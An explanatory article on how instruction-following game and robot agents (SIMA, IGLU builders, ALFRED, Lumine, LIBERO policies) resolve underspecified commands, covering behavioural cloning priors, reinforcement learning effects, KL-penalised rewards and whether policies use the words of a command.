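# How instruction-following game agents fill in underspecified commands

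## The agents, and what a vague command leaves open

An instruction-following game agent is a program that carries out commands in ordinary language, such as "chop down a tree", inside a simulated world. The world may be a commercial video game, a grid of coloured blocks or a model kitchen. Researchers use such worlds to study how language connects to action, because mistakes there have almost no consequences. The commands are usually short, so they leave out details, such as which tree to chop down. A command is underspecified when several outcomes or procedures in the current scene would satisfy it. The agent acts anyway, and its default is what it regularly does about a detail the command leaves open.

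### Three kinds of agent

SIMA (Scalable, Instructable, Multiworld Agent) is a Google DeepMind agent that plays 3D games. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues, 2024) describes the first version, SIMA 1, which takes the picture on the screen and a line of text as input and outputs key presses and mouse movements. It has no access to a score or to the game's internal state. The researchers trained it mostly on instructions that take less than about ten seconds to complete, so a typical command is "collect wood" rather than "build a village". SIMA 1 cannot write text, so it cannot ask what the user meant.

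Its successor, SIMA 2, can. It is a version of Gemini, Google's family of language-and-image models, with further training on gameplay. According to the SIMA Team's *SIMA 2* (2025), it takes in video frames, text and pictures, including sketches the user draws over the game screen. It outputs actions (96 keyboard keys, mouse clicks and mouse movements), messages to the user, and written reasoning that feeds into its later choices. Game agents from outside DeepMind also use a keyboard and mouse. *GameWAM* (2026) presents one and lists Game-TARS and Lumine as other recent examples.

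The builder agents in IGLU (Interactive Grounded Language Understanding, a competition at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2021 and 2022) work in a much smaller world. A person in the role of architect describes a structure in words, and the builder must build it in a zone of 11 by 11 by 9 cells, using blocks of six colours. *IGLU 2022* (Kiseleva, Skrynnik and colleagues, 2022) lists what the builder receives: a small first-person image, a count of the blocks it holds, a full map of the zone, its own position and angle of view, and the dialogue. It can step, jump, turn the camera, choose a colour, place a block, break a block or do nothing, and it decides when the job is over. Deciding whether to ask the architect a question was a separate task in the competition.

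*ALFRED* (Shridhar, Han and colleagues, 2019) pairs 8,055 demonstrations of household tasks with 25,743 written directives in AI2-THOR, a simulator of furnished rooms. Each directive has a goal sentence, such as "Rinse off a mug and place it in the coffee maker", and step-by-step instructions, which an experimenter can supply or withhold. The agent sees the room in first person and chooses among thirteen actions: five for moving and looking, seven for handling objects (pick up, put, open, close, switch on, switch off, slice), and Stop. Whenever it handles an object, it must also mark that object's pixels, so it has to choose a particular mug even if the directive doesn't specify which one.

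Many newer agents choose whole actions rather than individual movements. In EB-ALFRED, a later benchmark built on the same tasks, the agent picks actions like "navigate to" or "pick up", as *Vanguard* (2026) describes, and the software carries out the movements. SIMA's defaults can show in the path it takes or in how long it pauses at a menu. An EB-ALFRED agent doesn't control its path, so its defaults can only show in which objects it chooses and in what order.

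### What is missing from a command

People leave more out of their instructions as tasks involve more movements. In *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, Xu and Wu (2026) showed fifty people demonstrations of 15 object-moving tasks and had them write the instruction they would give another person. They checked whether each instruction included the action, object and destination of every movement. The average instruction was 9.1 words for tasks with one movement and only 15.8 for tasks with three or more. The share of these components that people mentioned fell from 0.95 to 0.74, and the share they named outright, without relying on the listener to look around, fell from 0.89 to 0.27. The tasks were for a robot arm, not a game, but the participants were addressing another human, and there is little reason to expect players to be more thorough.

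The most obvious gap for builders is which object a command refers to. In *IDAT*, Mohanty, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2024) describe an architect who gave an instruction to destroy two purple blocks and then build three green ones diagonally. The person playing the builder wanted to know which two purple blocks. Similarly, another architect ordered four blocks placed to the east of the highest block without saying what colour they should be.

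The command "collect wood", one of SIMA's tests in the Viking survival game Valheim, doesn't specify how much wood to collect, so one log satisfies it and so do forty. Abi Raad and colleagues detect success in some of these tests by reading the game's on-screen messages. An agent may well pass a test of that kind after collecting one log, even if a user would have wanted more.

The command "put the cup back" doesn't say where the cup should go. *VagueBench* (Qu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) created it by cutting "into the fridge" from a longer command. In IGLU, the reward also leaves location open, because it compares the shape of the finished structure with the target and ignores where the structure stands. A tower three cells too far east earns as much as one in the right place. If a builder trained on that reward alone still favoured one spot, the reward would not explain why.

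A command can specify the result and leave the method open. In VagueBench, "Heat the bread" is what remains of an instruction that had specified the microwave. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) gave four agents a much larger task in one paragraph. The agents were to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final enemy, by any means within the rules, and could share the work as they liked. They act by writing short programs rather than using a keyboard, and they needed 2,783 programs and a little over 27 hours. They also died 605 times. Some of those deaths were deliberate, since a player who jumps into the void comes back to life in bed, and emptying the dragon's arena of players resets the dragon when it gets stuck. The instruction set no penalty for dying. Some users would not care about the deaths and others would be appalled, and the agents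 could not tell from the paragraph which sort they were working for.

A command can also leave open *when to stop*. "Go to the campfire" doesn't specify what the agent should do after it arrives. The SIMA Team included stretches of inactivity in SIMA 2's training examples so that the agent stays still once it has finished, and some of the team's tests cap the number of actions the agent may take after success. ALFRED and IGLU use a simpler method, in which the agent explicitly chooses to end the episode.

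The last gap is *for what purpose*, and several of the others depend on it. In one demonstration, a user gave SIMA 2 a sketch of a tree and told it to find such an object and interact with it "in an appropriate way". The agent found a tree and chopped it down, which suits a player who needs timber but not one who wants shade. An experimenter can create most of the other gaps by deleting words from a complete command. *COCORELI* (2025), which studies a similar assembly task, produced 81 underspecified sentences by removing the name of a part, its colour or some of its coordinates. Purpose often can't be removed this way because the speaker never thought to state it.

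Xu and Wu's results suggest that this gap hurts performance the most, at least for robots. They tested π0.5, a vision-language-action model (a pretrained image-and-text model trained further to output actions). Its success rate fell by 4.5 percentage points when commands described the desired end state instead of the action, and by 15.2 points when they stated only the intention, as in "I want the objects sorted by color".

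### What does not count as underspecified

Whether a command is underspecified depends on the scene as well as the wording. A short or roundabout command can still leave only one thing to do. If a microwave is the only way to heat food in the kitchen, "heat the bread" has one method. If the kitchen also has a working stove, the same command is underspecified. Qu and colleagues call their shortened commands "vague", but they kept only those that human checkers unanimously judged still clear and executable. Much of their benchmark therefore tests whether an agent can handle short commands, rather than how it chooses between equally good options.

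Indirect wording is a similar case. *RoboAgent* (2026) points out that EB-ALFRED's instructions often describe the target by its looks or location, while the instructions in ALFWorld, a text-based version of ALFRED, name it. An agent may have to look around to find "the bin on the left", but the phrase still identifies one bin. Xu and Wu's robot results support this distinction between indirect and missing references. π0.5's success fell by 2.8 points when it could resolve the references by looking, and by 11.1 points when the references were missing altogether.

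Ambiguous wording is a different problem. "Hit the skeleton with the sword" could mean that the player should swing the sword or that the skeleton is holding it. The speaker had one meaning in mind, and an agent that acts on the other has misunderstood. "Chop down a tree" has a single meaning, but forty trees may fit it, and the speaker may have no preference among them. The literature does not consistently distinguish these two problems. *3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection* (2026) uses "ambiguity" both for commands that several objects fit and for verbs with conflicting readings. Its example of the second, "deal with the cup", could mean standing the cup upright, moving it or throwing it away. This example is borderline, because it could be seen as a verb with several senses or as a clear request with its purpose missing. People also disagree about such cases. When three annotators reviewed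 100 IGLU instructions again, Mohanty and colleagues found only "fair" agreement, which is fairly low on the usual scale.

Unlike a vague command, an impossible one cannot be satisfied by any action. Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026), in *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, sort commands that a robot should not simply execute into eight categories. Some commands could be carried out in several ways, such as "move the wooden block" when there are several on the table, or "hand me my favorite drink" when the robot doesn't know the user's tastes. Others are impossible because they involve a rubber duck that is not in the room, a keyboard that has to go inside a cup, or a block that must be handed over without being touched. *ADEPTS* (2025), a framework for designing agents, also treats judging whether a task is feasible and noticing missing information as separate abilities.

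Models are poor at both. The best model Yeke and colleagues tested without special prompting held back on 39.0% of 6,069 such instructions, and a model Google built for planning robot actions held back on 16.5%. They count any attempt at an underspecified command as a failure. That is defensible for a robot working around breakable things, but it seems too strict for a game, where a player who asks for a tree does not want to be asked to choose among forty. Users often want the agent to act on a default, which is one reason to ask where the default comes from.

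### Where a default could come from

An agent chooses its actions with a policy, a function from what it sees and is told to probabilities over its next actions. A policy might give "step left" a probability of 0.7 and "step right" 0.3, so a single run shows only one of the actions the agent could have taken. Establishing a default requires repeated runs from the same or similar starting points.

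The agents' policies are trained by behavioural cloning, reinforcement learning, or both. Behavioural cloning trains a policy to predict the actions that demonstrators took in the same situation. SIMA's demonstrators were people, while ALFRED's demonstrations came from a planning program with complete knowledge of the room. The policy learns to predict both what the command asked for and what the demonstrator happened to choose, because cloning does not distinguish between them. Reinforcement learning scores the results of the agent's own actions and makes the actions that led to higher scores more likely. The SIMA Team used it on SIMA 2 after an initial stage of imitation, and IGLU's organisers used it for their baseline builder.

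Suppose a user playing Valheim types "get some food" to such an agent when a raspberry bush and a deer are in view. Either picking berries or hunting the deer would satisfy the command, but over many runs the agent picks berries nine times in ten.

The agent may go for berries because the people whose play it learned from mostly picked berries when somebody mentioned food. Or its network may detect a still, bright red bush against green more easily than a brown deer that runs away, so that the agent walks towards the bush even if the demonstrators split evenly between the two. Or training may have left the agent with something that favours having berries over having venison, and it acts to get them. All three would look the same on screen. They can also combine, since the human players may have picked berries because berries are easy to spot.

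The first two explanations fit the idea of a prior, which is the probability an agent in effect gives to each goal or action before the words of the command narrow it down. Abi Raad and colleagues warn of an extreme case. Put an agent in front of a knife, a cutting board and a carrot, and it may work out that it should cut the carrot without using the instruction at all. With the bush and the deer, Bayes' rule shows how a prior would come through in the agent's choice:

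$$\frac{P(\text{berries}\mid\text{command, scene})}{P(\text{deer}\mid\text{command, scene})}=\frac{P(\text{command}\mid\text{berries, scene})}{P(\text{command}\mid\text{deer, scene})}\times\frac{P(\text{berries}\mid\text{scene})}{P(\text{deer}\mid\text{scene})}$$

The first fraction on the right measures how much better the words suit one goal than the other. "Get some food" suits both about equally, so the fraction is close to 1 and barely changes the odds based on the scene alone. Suppose those odds come from probabilities of 0.5 for chopping a nearby tree, 0.45 for picking berries and 0.05 for hunting the deer. The command rules out the tree, leaving odds of nine to one for berries over deer. "In effect" means that the network's choices come out as if it did this calculation, though it need not do so anywhere.

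We can provisionally define a preference as a lasting tendency to bring about one outcome over another, by whatever means work and even when that takes extra effort. An agent that preferred berries would walk around a fence to reach them, find another way if that route were closed, and pass a deer that was nearer and easier to take.

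## How training turns examples into defaults

Behavioural cloning gives an agent its first defaults, because it copies how often people did each thing as well as how they did it. For each moment of recorded play, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the player's action, and training minimises the average loss. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), by DeepMind's Interactive Agents Group, explains that, apart from a constant, this average equals the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the players' behaviour and the agent's. KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero only when the two are identical, so minimising the loss trains the agent to match the players.

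### Copying the players' frequencies

Suppose a dataset contains the command "get wood" many times, always in scenes with a tree, some fallen branches and a storage chest. Players chop the tree in 70% of cases, pick up branches in 25% and take wood from the chest in 5%. A network that assigns these same probabilities to the three options has an average loss of 0.75. A network that assigns 98% to chopping and 1% to each of the others has a loss of 1.40, because it gives very low probability to what players did in 30% of the examples. The average loss is lowest when the network's probabilities match how often players chose each option.

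The agent doesn't choose "chop the tree" in one go, of course. It chooses key presses, and each key press may serve several goals:

$$P(\text{action}\mid\text{scene, command})=\sum_{\text{goals}}P(\text{goal}\mid\text{scene, command})\times P(\text{action}\mid\text{scene, goal})$$

The formula assumes that the command affects the action only through the goal. Suppose players step left 90% of the time when they mean to chop, 20% when they mean to pick up branches and never when they mean to open the chest. The cloned agent then steps left with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.68. After a few steps towards the tree, the screen looks like the recordings of people who were going to chop, so the share for chopping rises and the agent usually keeps heading for the tree. This can happen even if the network doesn't represent goals.

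The agent's behavior also depends on how it picks from its probabilities. If it samples, it chops in about 70% of runs, but if it always takes the most likely of the three options, it chops every time, and a moderate habit among the players looks like a fixed rule in the agent. An agent trained on DeepMind's playroom recordings might never move if it always took the most likely key press, because people in those recordings pressed nothing at most time steps.

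SIMA 1 makes a further adjustment at run time so that the words count for more. As Abi Raad and colleagues describe, it scores every action with the command and again without it, then moves further in the direction of the difference:

$$\pi_{\text{CFG}}=\pi(\text{image, language})+\lambda\,\big(\pi(\text{image, language})-\pi(\text{image},\cdot)\big)$$

The π's are logits, the scores that the network turns into probabilities, and λ sets the strength of the adjustment. By Bayes' rule, the difference between the two scores reflects only how well the words suit each option. The adjustment therefore makes the agent less likely to chase a deer when told to "get wood". The command suits the tree and the branches about equally, so their 70-to-25 ratio stays about the same. Without the adjustment, the agent did noticeably worse in three research environments, though still better than a version with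 no language.

With enough data the copy should be close, at least in theory. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved guarantees for cloning with this loss that cover whole sequences of actions, including those of demonstrators who act partly at random. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) gives a bound of this kind for a finite set Π of candidate policies. With probability at least 1 − δ,

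$$D_{H^2}\left(\mathbb{P}^{\pi^\star},\mathbb{P}^{\hat\pi}\right)\le\frac{12\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The left-hand side is the squared Hellinger distance, another measure of the gap between the demonstrator's distribution and the clone's. Doubling the number of demonstrations, n, halves the bound. The bound assumes that the demonstrator's policy is among the candidates, which fails if people based their choices on something the agent can't see. For example, players may have picked up branches because their axe broke ten minutes earlier. An agent whose memory doesn't reach back that far will pick up branches a quarter of the time whether or not it has an axe.

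In *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment similar to the wood example in the console game Bleeding Edge. At the start of a match, players cross a small island to one of three jumppads, which launch them onto different parts of the main island. The researchers first trained an agent to imitate 9,875 hours of ordinary play, with no commands. In 1,000 attempts from the small island, it reached a jumppad 56% of the time and favoured the middle one, as human players did. They then trained it further on 300 successful runs, 100 to each jumppad. Its success rate rose to 89%, and it used the three jumppads more evenly.

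The network and the starting points were the same, so the new mix of examples is the obvious explanation for the new default. The first copy often failed, though, with 44% of attempts reaching no pad. Jelley and colleagues attribute this to differences between the recordings and the test, such as training on thirteen characters and testing on one. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022), a general Minecraft agent began making wooden and stone tools after further cloning on a narrower set of recordings. This result also suggests that examples shape defaults, but it is harder to interpret because the agent could have changed its habits or just become more skilled.

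### Whose choices the agent copies

SIMA's developers collected most of their gameplay in two ways, and "get wood" means something different in each. In one, a single player played freely, usually from the game's normal starting point, and afterwards wrote down what they had been doing at each moment. *SIMA 2* warns that these descriptions are "not causally tied to the player's intent". The player was not following a command, so which actions are paired with "get wood" depends partly on how people describe what they have already done.

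That can shift a default a long way. Suppose that of every 100 clips of free play, 70 still show players chopping, 25 picking up branches and 5 using the chest. Players describe chopping as "chop down a tree" nine times in ten and as "get wood" once. They describe picking up branches as "get wood" four times in ten, and they always describe using the chest as "open the chest". The clips labelled "get wood" therefore include 7 of chopping and 10 of picking up branches. An agent cloned from these clips would respond to "get wood" by going for branches 59% of the time, although the players mostly chopped.

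The other method is setter-solver play, in which one person, the setter, watches the game and gives live instructions to another, the solver, who plays. Because the instruction comes first, the solver has to decide whatever it leaves unspecified, which makes this much better evidence of how people interpret a vague command.

DeepMind had already used setters and solvers in the playroom, where it collected 610,608 episodes. The setter received a prompt such as "Ask the other player to bring you one or more objects", looked around the room and made up an instruction, on average 7.5 words long. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) lists other prompts, such as asking the other player to "lift something" or to go "somewhere". The setter made some of the choices the prompt left open, and the solver made the rest.

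In one playroom episode, the setter looked at a red toy aeroplane and typed "please lift the object next to the magenta table". The solver went to the table and lifted a blue keyboard that was also next to it. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* counts the episode as a success. So in the training data, lifting the keyboard is the right response to that sentence in that room, even though the setter presumably meant the aeroplane.

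A default may therefore be a copied human preference. The agent learns how often solvers chop trees, but not whether they do it because they enjoy it or because branches are hard to spot. It can also pick up some of the outward signs of a preference. If solvers walked around fences to get to trees, the agent will tend to do so too, at least in similar scenes.

The developers' choices also affect the shares. They cut most of the gameplay into clips with one instruction each, filter out low-quality clips and give some datasets more weight than others. They also add recordings of people doing set tasks, such as "Craft a stone axe", from a saved point in the game. If a quality filter removed half the chopping clips from the original wood example, the shares would become 54%, 38% and 8%, even though the players had behaved the same way.

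### What a reward changes

Reinforcement learning can produce defaults that hardly any player had. Cloning usually comes first because reinforcement learning is slow when the agent rarely succeeds. As *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* points out, an agent that succeeds once in a thousand attempts needs about a thousand attempts to produce one success that can be rewarded. *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) describes imitation as giving the agent a "behavioural prior" that makes later reinforcement learning more efficient.

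After cloning, the SIMA Team trained SIMA 2 on tasks that a program can check. According to *SIMA 2*, each task consists of a saved game state, an instruction and a function that tests whether the agent succeeded. Contractors explored from random points in the games and suggested most of the tasks. The team found more by running the checking functions over recorded human play to find moments when somebody had completed a goal, then pairing each moment with a nearby saved state. It dropped tasks that people couldn't finish within a time limit. The agent earns reward for completing a task or correctly answering a question about the game world. Some tasks carry extra rewards meant to make the agent better at following instructions and easier to control.

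A check of this kind usually doesn't specify a method. In the team's research environments, for instance, the test for "Gather wood" is whether the agent acquires the wood. Suppose the agent in the invented example gets a reward of 1 for any wood, and succeeds in 60% of its attempts at chopping, 90% at picking up branches and 95% at the chest. The policy with the highest average reward goes to the chest every time, although only one player in twenty went there.

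Whether training actually gets there is another matter. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analysed an idealised learner that chooses directly among outcomes. The balance between outcomes i and j changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i a_i-p_j a_j$$

Here p is the outcome's current probability and a is its advantage, which is its reward minus the agent's current average reward. In the wood example, the average starts at 0.69, and the product of probability and advantage is −0.065 for chopping, 0.052 for branches and 0.013 for the chest. The chest has the largest advantage, but the agent tries it so rarely that the product is four times larger for branches. Under the equation, with these starting values, branches soon overtake chopping and pass 90% probability, while the chest takes dozens of times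 longer to overtake branches. Training could easily stop in between and leave an agent that picks up branches, a result one would not predict from either the players' habits or the success rates alone.

The equation also applies to details that the reward ignores. Suppose chopping and picking up branches earn the same reward, and the only other outcome is coming back with nothing. Both have the same positive advantage, so whichever is already more common grows faster. Sinha and colleagues conclude that the agent ends up with one outcome even when rewards are equal. That seems slightly too strong, because if *every* outcome earned the same reward, all the advantages would be zero and the shares would change only by chance. But real agents do sometimes fail, and the effect has appeared in a small grid world with four equally rewarding regions. An agent trained there with GRPO, a standard method,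 went mostly to one region, even with an added incentive for variety.

When Jelley and colleagues used rewards to steer their agent towards a single jumppad, its starting habits affected how well it learned. It learned to reach the left pad consistently. With the right pad as the target, it got there only about 40% of the time after a day of play, although the two tasks look equally hard. Before the reward training, only 1% of the agent's runs that reached the right pad had begun on the right-hand side of the island, so it almost never earned the reward from there. The researchers solved the problem by doing further cloning on their preferred runs before the reward stage.

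Developers can hold the agent closer to its cloned habits by subtracting a penalty from the reward. The usual penalty is the KL divergence from the cloned policy, multiplied by a number β. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy under this penalty. Setting the derivative of reward minus penalty to zero, with the probabilities constrained to add up to 1, gives

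$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y)\propto\pi_{\text{cloned}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

In words, each option's new share is proportional to its old share times an exponential of its reward. With β = 0.5, the wood example comes out at about 56% chopping, 36% branches and 8% chest, which is not far from what the players did. Smaller values of β give very different agents:

| Invented "get wood" agent | Chop | Branches | Chest |
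|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 60% | 90% | 95% |
| Cloned, sampling | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| Cloned, always the likeliest option | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward with penalty, β = 0.5 | 56% | 36% | 8% |
| Reward with penalty, β = 0.05 | under 1% | 64% | 35% |
| Reward with penalty, β = 0.01 | 0% | 3% | 97% |
| Reward alone, best policy | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, prove the general version for language models trained on problems with checkable answers. For any fixed penalty strength β, if the best strategy earns enough more reward than the next best, it gets nearly all the probability. When two options earn the same reward, the exponentials cancel and the players' ratio between them survives at any β. The penalty therefore preserves exactly those defaults that don't affect the reward, and without it they can drift.

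It is hard to say how many of SIMA 2's cloned defaults survived its reinforcement learning. The SIMA Team's description of that stage mentions no penalty for departing from the cloned behavior. Jelley and colleagues tried such a penalty and found it unnecessary, probably because they were retraining only the last layer of their network, which limited how much the agent's behavior could change.

Reinforcement learning is also more likely than cloning to produce anything resembling a preference, because it rewards the agent for reaching an outcome by any means that works, while cloning trains it to copy what the players did. In the wood example, though, the rewarded outcome is having wood, which the command specified. The chest is just the most reliable way to get it, so an agent trained this way might well ignore an empty chest.

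### Standing still

After SIMA 2 finishes a task, it still has to choose an action at every time step, and pressing nothing is one of the options. Ordinary gameplay is a poor guide to what it should do then, because a player who has collected enough wood normally goes on to build something with it, and a clip cut to fit "get wood" ends at about the moment the player has enough.

The SIMA Team put its examples of inactivity in its "bridge data", a relatively small set of high-quality clips to which another model, Gemini Pro, added written reasoning and dialogue. In the cloning formula, these examples raise the probability of doing nothing in scenes where the agent has already satisfied the command.

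The team's tests favour the same behaviour in other ways besides capping the number of actions after success. For some tasks, on-screen text that signals success has to stay up for several seconds, which *SIMA 2* says selects for "more intentional behavior". Other tests give the agent a series of instructions, each supplied only after the previous one is done. Testing doesn't itself change the network, but developers can use the results to choose between versions. In a later stage, Gemini sets the tasks and lowers the agent's score for unnecessary actions, and these scores are used in training.

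People don't behave this way without training. Abi Raad and colleagues had experienced players attempt a set of tasks in the space game No Man's Sky, where any irrelevant action before the task counted as a failure. The players passed only 60%, and some apparently failed because they did something unnecessary first, such as opening the starship menu when told to recharge the mining beam. SIMA 2 stands quietly next to a felled tree because its developers wanted an agent that waits for the next instruction. It isn't copying the habits of ordinary players, and we don't need to assume that it prefers to rest. A studio that wanted a livelier companion could presumably train one to keep chopping.

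## What the agent does when the words say little

Abi Raad and colleagues warn that if a scene contains a knife, a cutting board and a carrot, an agent that passes "cut the carrot" hasn't necessarily used the text. They advise testing several different instructions from the same starting point. Many tasks in their research environments also include distractor objects, and an agent that touches one fails immediately.

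The carrot scene is also relevant to vague commands, which leave the choice mostly to the scene and the agent's training. The agent's *instruction-free policy* is how it acts from the scene alone, either because an experimenter has removed the command or because training never supplied one. Observing this policy is the closest we can get to directly measuring the prior in the berries and deer example.

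### Agents that never had commands

Abi Raad and colleagues trained and tested a version of SIMA 1 without text input. On their No Man's Sky tasks, it succeeded 11% of the time, against 34% for the ordinary agent and 60% for experienced players. Some of the tasks are as simple as "walk forward", which an agent that imitates an average player will often do unprompted. So the 11% is roughly the share of tasks for which the scene and general habits are enough. The ordinary agent may well have used the text even in tasks it could have managed without it, so these results don't show that it ignored the text in a third of its successes.

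The text-free version also did much worse than SIMA 1 in every environment the researchers measured. They trained it only once, and SIMA 1 three times, but the gaps are large enough that this probably makes little difference. The bigger limitation is that a success rate doesn't show what the agent did in the 89% of attempts that failed, where its default behavior would be visible.

ByteDance Seed's Lumine (2025) plays the role-playing game Genshin Impact. Its base model learned from 1,731 hours of human play, almost none of it paired with instructions. The base model readily picks up nearby objects, talks to nearby characters and attacks nearby enemies. It has trouble with tasks that require ignoring these, such as going to a particular place. The developers attribute this to "behavioral inertia". After a fight, it tends to keep moving forward and miss the treasure chest it has just unlocked.

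Handling nearby objects was also the first skill the model learned, from under 100 hours of recordings, while navigation was among the last. Pressing a key when a flower is within reach is presumably one of the easiest patterns in the recordings to learn, which may explain part of this default. The players' instructions may explain some more of it, since ByteDance asked its contractors to finish the main storyline and explore over 80% of the map. The developers then cut 95% of the idle moments, so the agent learned from recordings in which players seemed much busier than they had been.

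Training Lumine on another 200 hours of recordings, this time with instructions, raised its success on simple tasks by 61%, to over 80% in every category. The gain was only 23% for collecting things, which the base model already did well. Success doubled on combat tasks, which require the agent to open the chest after the fight. Instructions seem to matter most for things the agent wouldn't have done anyway, although the extra training probably also improved its skill.

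It is tempting to treat the instruction-free policy as what the agent would do if left to please itself. For an agent that learned from commanded play, though, it is an average over the commands people gave:

$$p(a\mid s)=\sum_c p(c\mid s)\,\pi(a\mid s,c)$$

Suppose that, in a kitchen scene with a carrot, the people giving instructions asked players to cut the carrot 80% of the time, lift it 15% of the time and throw it in the bin 5% of the time, and the players always complied. An agent that imitated the players perfectly but received no text input would cut the carrot in 80% of runs. That rate would come from how often people asked for cutting, even though it would look like the agent's own preference.

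The average behavior in the training data is different when the players weren't given instructions. *NitroGen* (2026) presents an agent trained to imitate 40,000 hours of public gameplay videos from more than 1,000 games. Its defaults should be closer to what players choose for themselves, or at least what they choose when making a video.

### When the scene predicts the command

Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, use Bayes' rule to work out when a command makes no difference. They study vision-language-action models for robots, but the result applies to any policy that takes a scene and a command:

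$$\pi(a\mid s,c)=\frac{p(c\mid a,s)}{p(c\mid s)}\;p(a\mid s)$$

The last term is the instruction-free policy. The fraction is how often the command accompanies this action, divided by how often it occurs in the scene overall. If "put the carrot in the bin" is eleven times as common before that action as it is in the scene overall, the command multiplies the action's probability by eleven. If the fraction is 1 for every action, the command changes nothing and the agent follows its instruction-free policy.

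That happens when the scene already determines the command. If everyone who stood at that cutting board was told to cut the carrot, the words add nothing to what the agent can see. Lian and colleagues focus on such scenes, but the formula gives the same answer for vague wording, as it did for "get some food". "Deal with the carrot" could leave the fraction close to 1 even in a kitchen where people ask for many different things.

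They also derive a limit on how much a command can tell the agent about what to do:

$$I(c;a\mid s)=H(c\mid s)-H(c\mid a,s)\le H(c\mid s)$$

The conditional entropy H(*c* | *s*) measures how uncertain the command is to somebody who can see the scene. The mutual information I(*c*; *a* | *s*) measures how much knowing either the command or the action reduces uncertainty about the other, once the scene is known. It can't exceed H(*c* | *s*). If a kitchen always comes with the same command, the entropy is zero. If nine instructions in ten are "cut the carrot" and the tenth is "bin it", the entropy is 0.47 bits, and ten equally common commands give 3.3 bits. The mutual information can be much lower than the entropy, because having five ways of saying "cut the carrot" raises the entropy without changing what anyone does.

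Lian and colleagues trained policies with the instructions hidden and compared them with ordinary ones. They used RoboCasa, a set of simulated household tasks, and LIBERO, a robot-arm benchmark in four parts.

| Test | Relation of scene to task | Success without words | Success with words |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa | Scene strongly suggests the task | 44.6% | 47.8% |
| LIBERO Object | One task per scene | 99.6% | 98.8% |
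| LIBERO Spatial | One task per scene | 90.2% | 97.8% |
| LIBERO Long | One task per scene | 86.0% | 92.0% |
| LIBERO Goal | Many tasks share a scene | 9.8% | 97.4% |

On LIBERO Object, the policy without words did slightly better than the ordinary policy, by the equivalent of four attempts in 500. A developer who saw only the ordinary policy's score there could easily conclude that it understood its instructions. LIBERO Goal is more informative because its ten tasks all use the same bowls, stove and drawer. The 9.8% is what one would expect from a policy that always does the same one of the ten tasks or picks among them at random.

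The training data include 50 demonstrations of each of the ten tasks, so a policy that imitated them faithfully without instructions should choose each task about a tenth of the time. But Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, found that policies trained with instructions on these tasks defaulted to one task involving the stove when the instruction was gibberish or blank. A likely reason is that the policies never saw a meaningless instruction in training, so they had not learned to spread their choices. Removing the instructions from a trained agent may therefore produce different behaviour from training an agent without them.

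Most of a gameplay recording gives a good clue to the instruction, even though games should be less predictable than a robot's tabletop. A player standing in a forest might get dozens of different commands, but once the player is swinging an axe at a tree, an onlooker hardly needs to read the instruction. The uncertainty is concentrated in the few moments when the player could still do several things, and these moments also determine the agent's default behavior. Lumine's developers took their instruction examples from such moments by finding points where the player switched activity, cutting out about four seconds around each, and having a language model write the instruction.

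### Why the network may stop using the words

A scene that predicts the command doesn't force a network to ignore the text. It only removes most of the reason to use it. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APT*, express this in terms of the average loss in behavioural cloning. With L for the lowest loss a policy can reach,

$$L_{\text{with words}}\le L_{\text{without words}}\le L_{\text{with words}}+H(c\mid s)$$

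In the kitchen where nine commands in ten are "cut the carrot", learning to use the words can lower the loss by at most 0.33, which is a small gain. Xu and colleagues argue that training tends to produce a policy that ignores the words because such a policy is simpler.

That last step depends on inductive bias, the tendency of a network or learning method to settle on one solution when the data allow several. Xie and Alanwar tested this tendency with LIBERO Goal, where the words normally matter. In one training run, they painted a small coloured square in the corner of every training picture, with a different colour for each of the ten tasks. The square alone identified the task, so the policy no longer needed the instruction. If predictability were all that mattered, the policy should have started to rely on the square.

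When the square and the instruction disagreed, the policy still followed the instruction in 92% of attempts, compared with 93% for a policy trained without squares. Xie and Alanwar suggest that the network could already handle language from its earlier training, so it fitted the demonstrations before it needed to learn about the squares. In LIBERO Object, by contrast, the useful clue is the layout of the objects, which the vision part of the network already represents. That explanation is plausible, but the experiment covers one model and about 15,000 training steps, and a longer run might have ended differently.

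*When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) compares robot policies built on different pretrained vision-language models and finds that their reliance on visual shortcuts varies substantially with the model, even on the same data. This supports the idea that the starting network, and not only the demonstrations, affects how heavily an agent relies on the scene. Two game agents cloned from identical recordings could respond differently to "deal with the carrot" because one began with a better grasp of language.

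An agent can also learn to associate a word with a location. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) reports that some robot policies went to where the scene's usual task happens, while the π family, which includes π0.5, went to where the named object had been during training. A game agent with the π family's habit might respond to "get wood" by running to where the trees stood in its training recordings.

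### Training methods that strengthen the words

Lian and colleagues address this by training a policy with and without the command at the same time, and rewarding the difference. Their network reads its input in order, and each part of the input can use only what came before it. They add 64 slots, called action queries, that collect information for the part of the network that outputs movements. The picture comes first in both branches, but the queries come before the command in one and after it in the other, so only the second branch's queries can use the command. Both branches learn to reproduce the demonstrated movement.

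An additional term in the training objective favours queries that make the command easier to guess than from the picture alone. By Bayes' rule, this term approximates the logarithm of the fraction in the formula above. Ignoring the command doesn't improve a policy's score on this term, because its movements then contain no information about the command beyond what is in the picture. At run time the developers use only the branch with the command.

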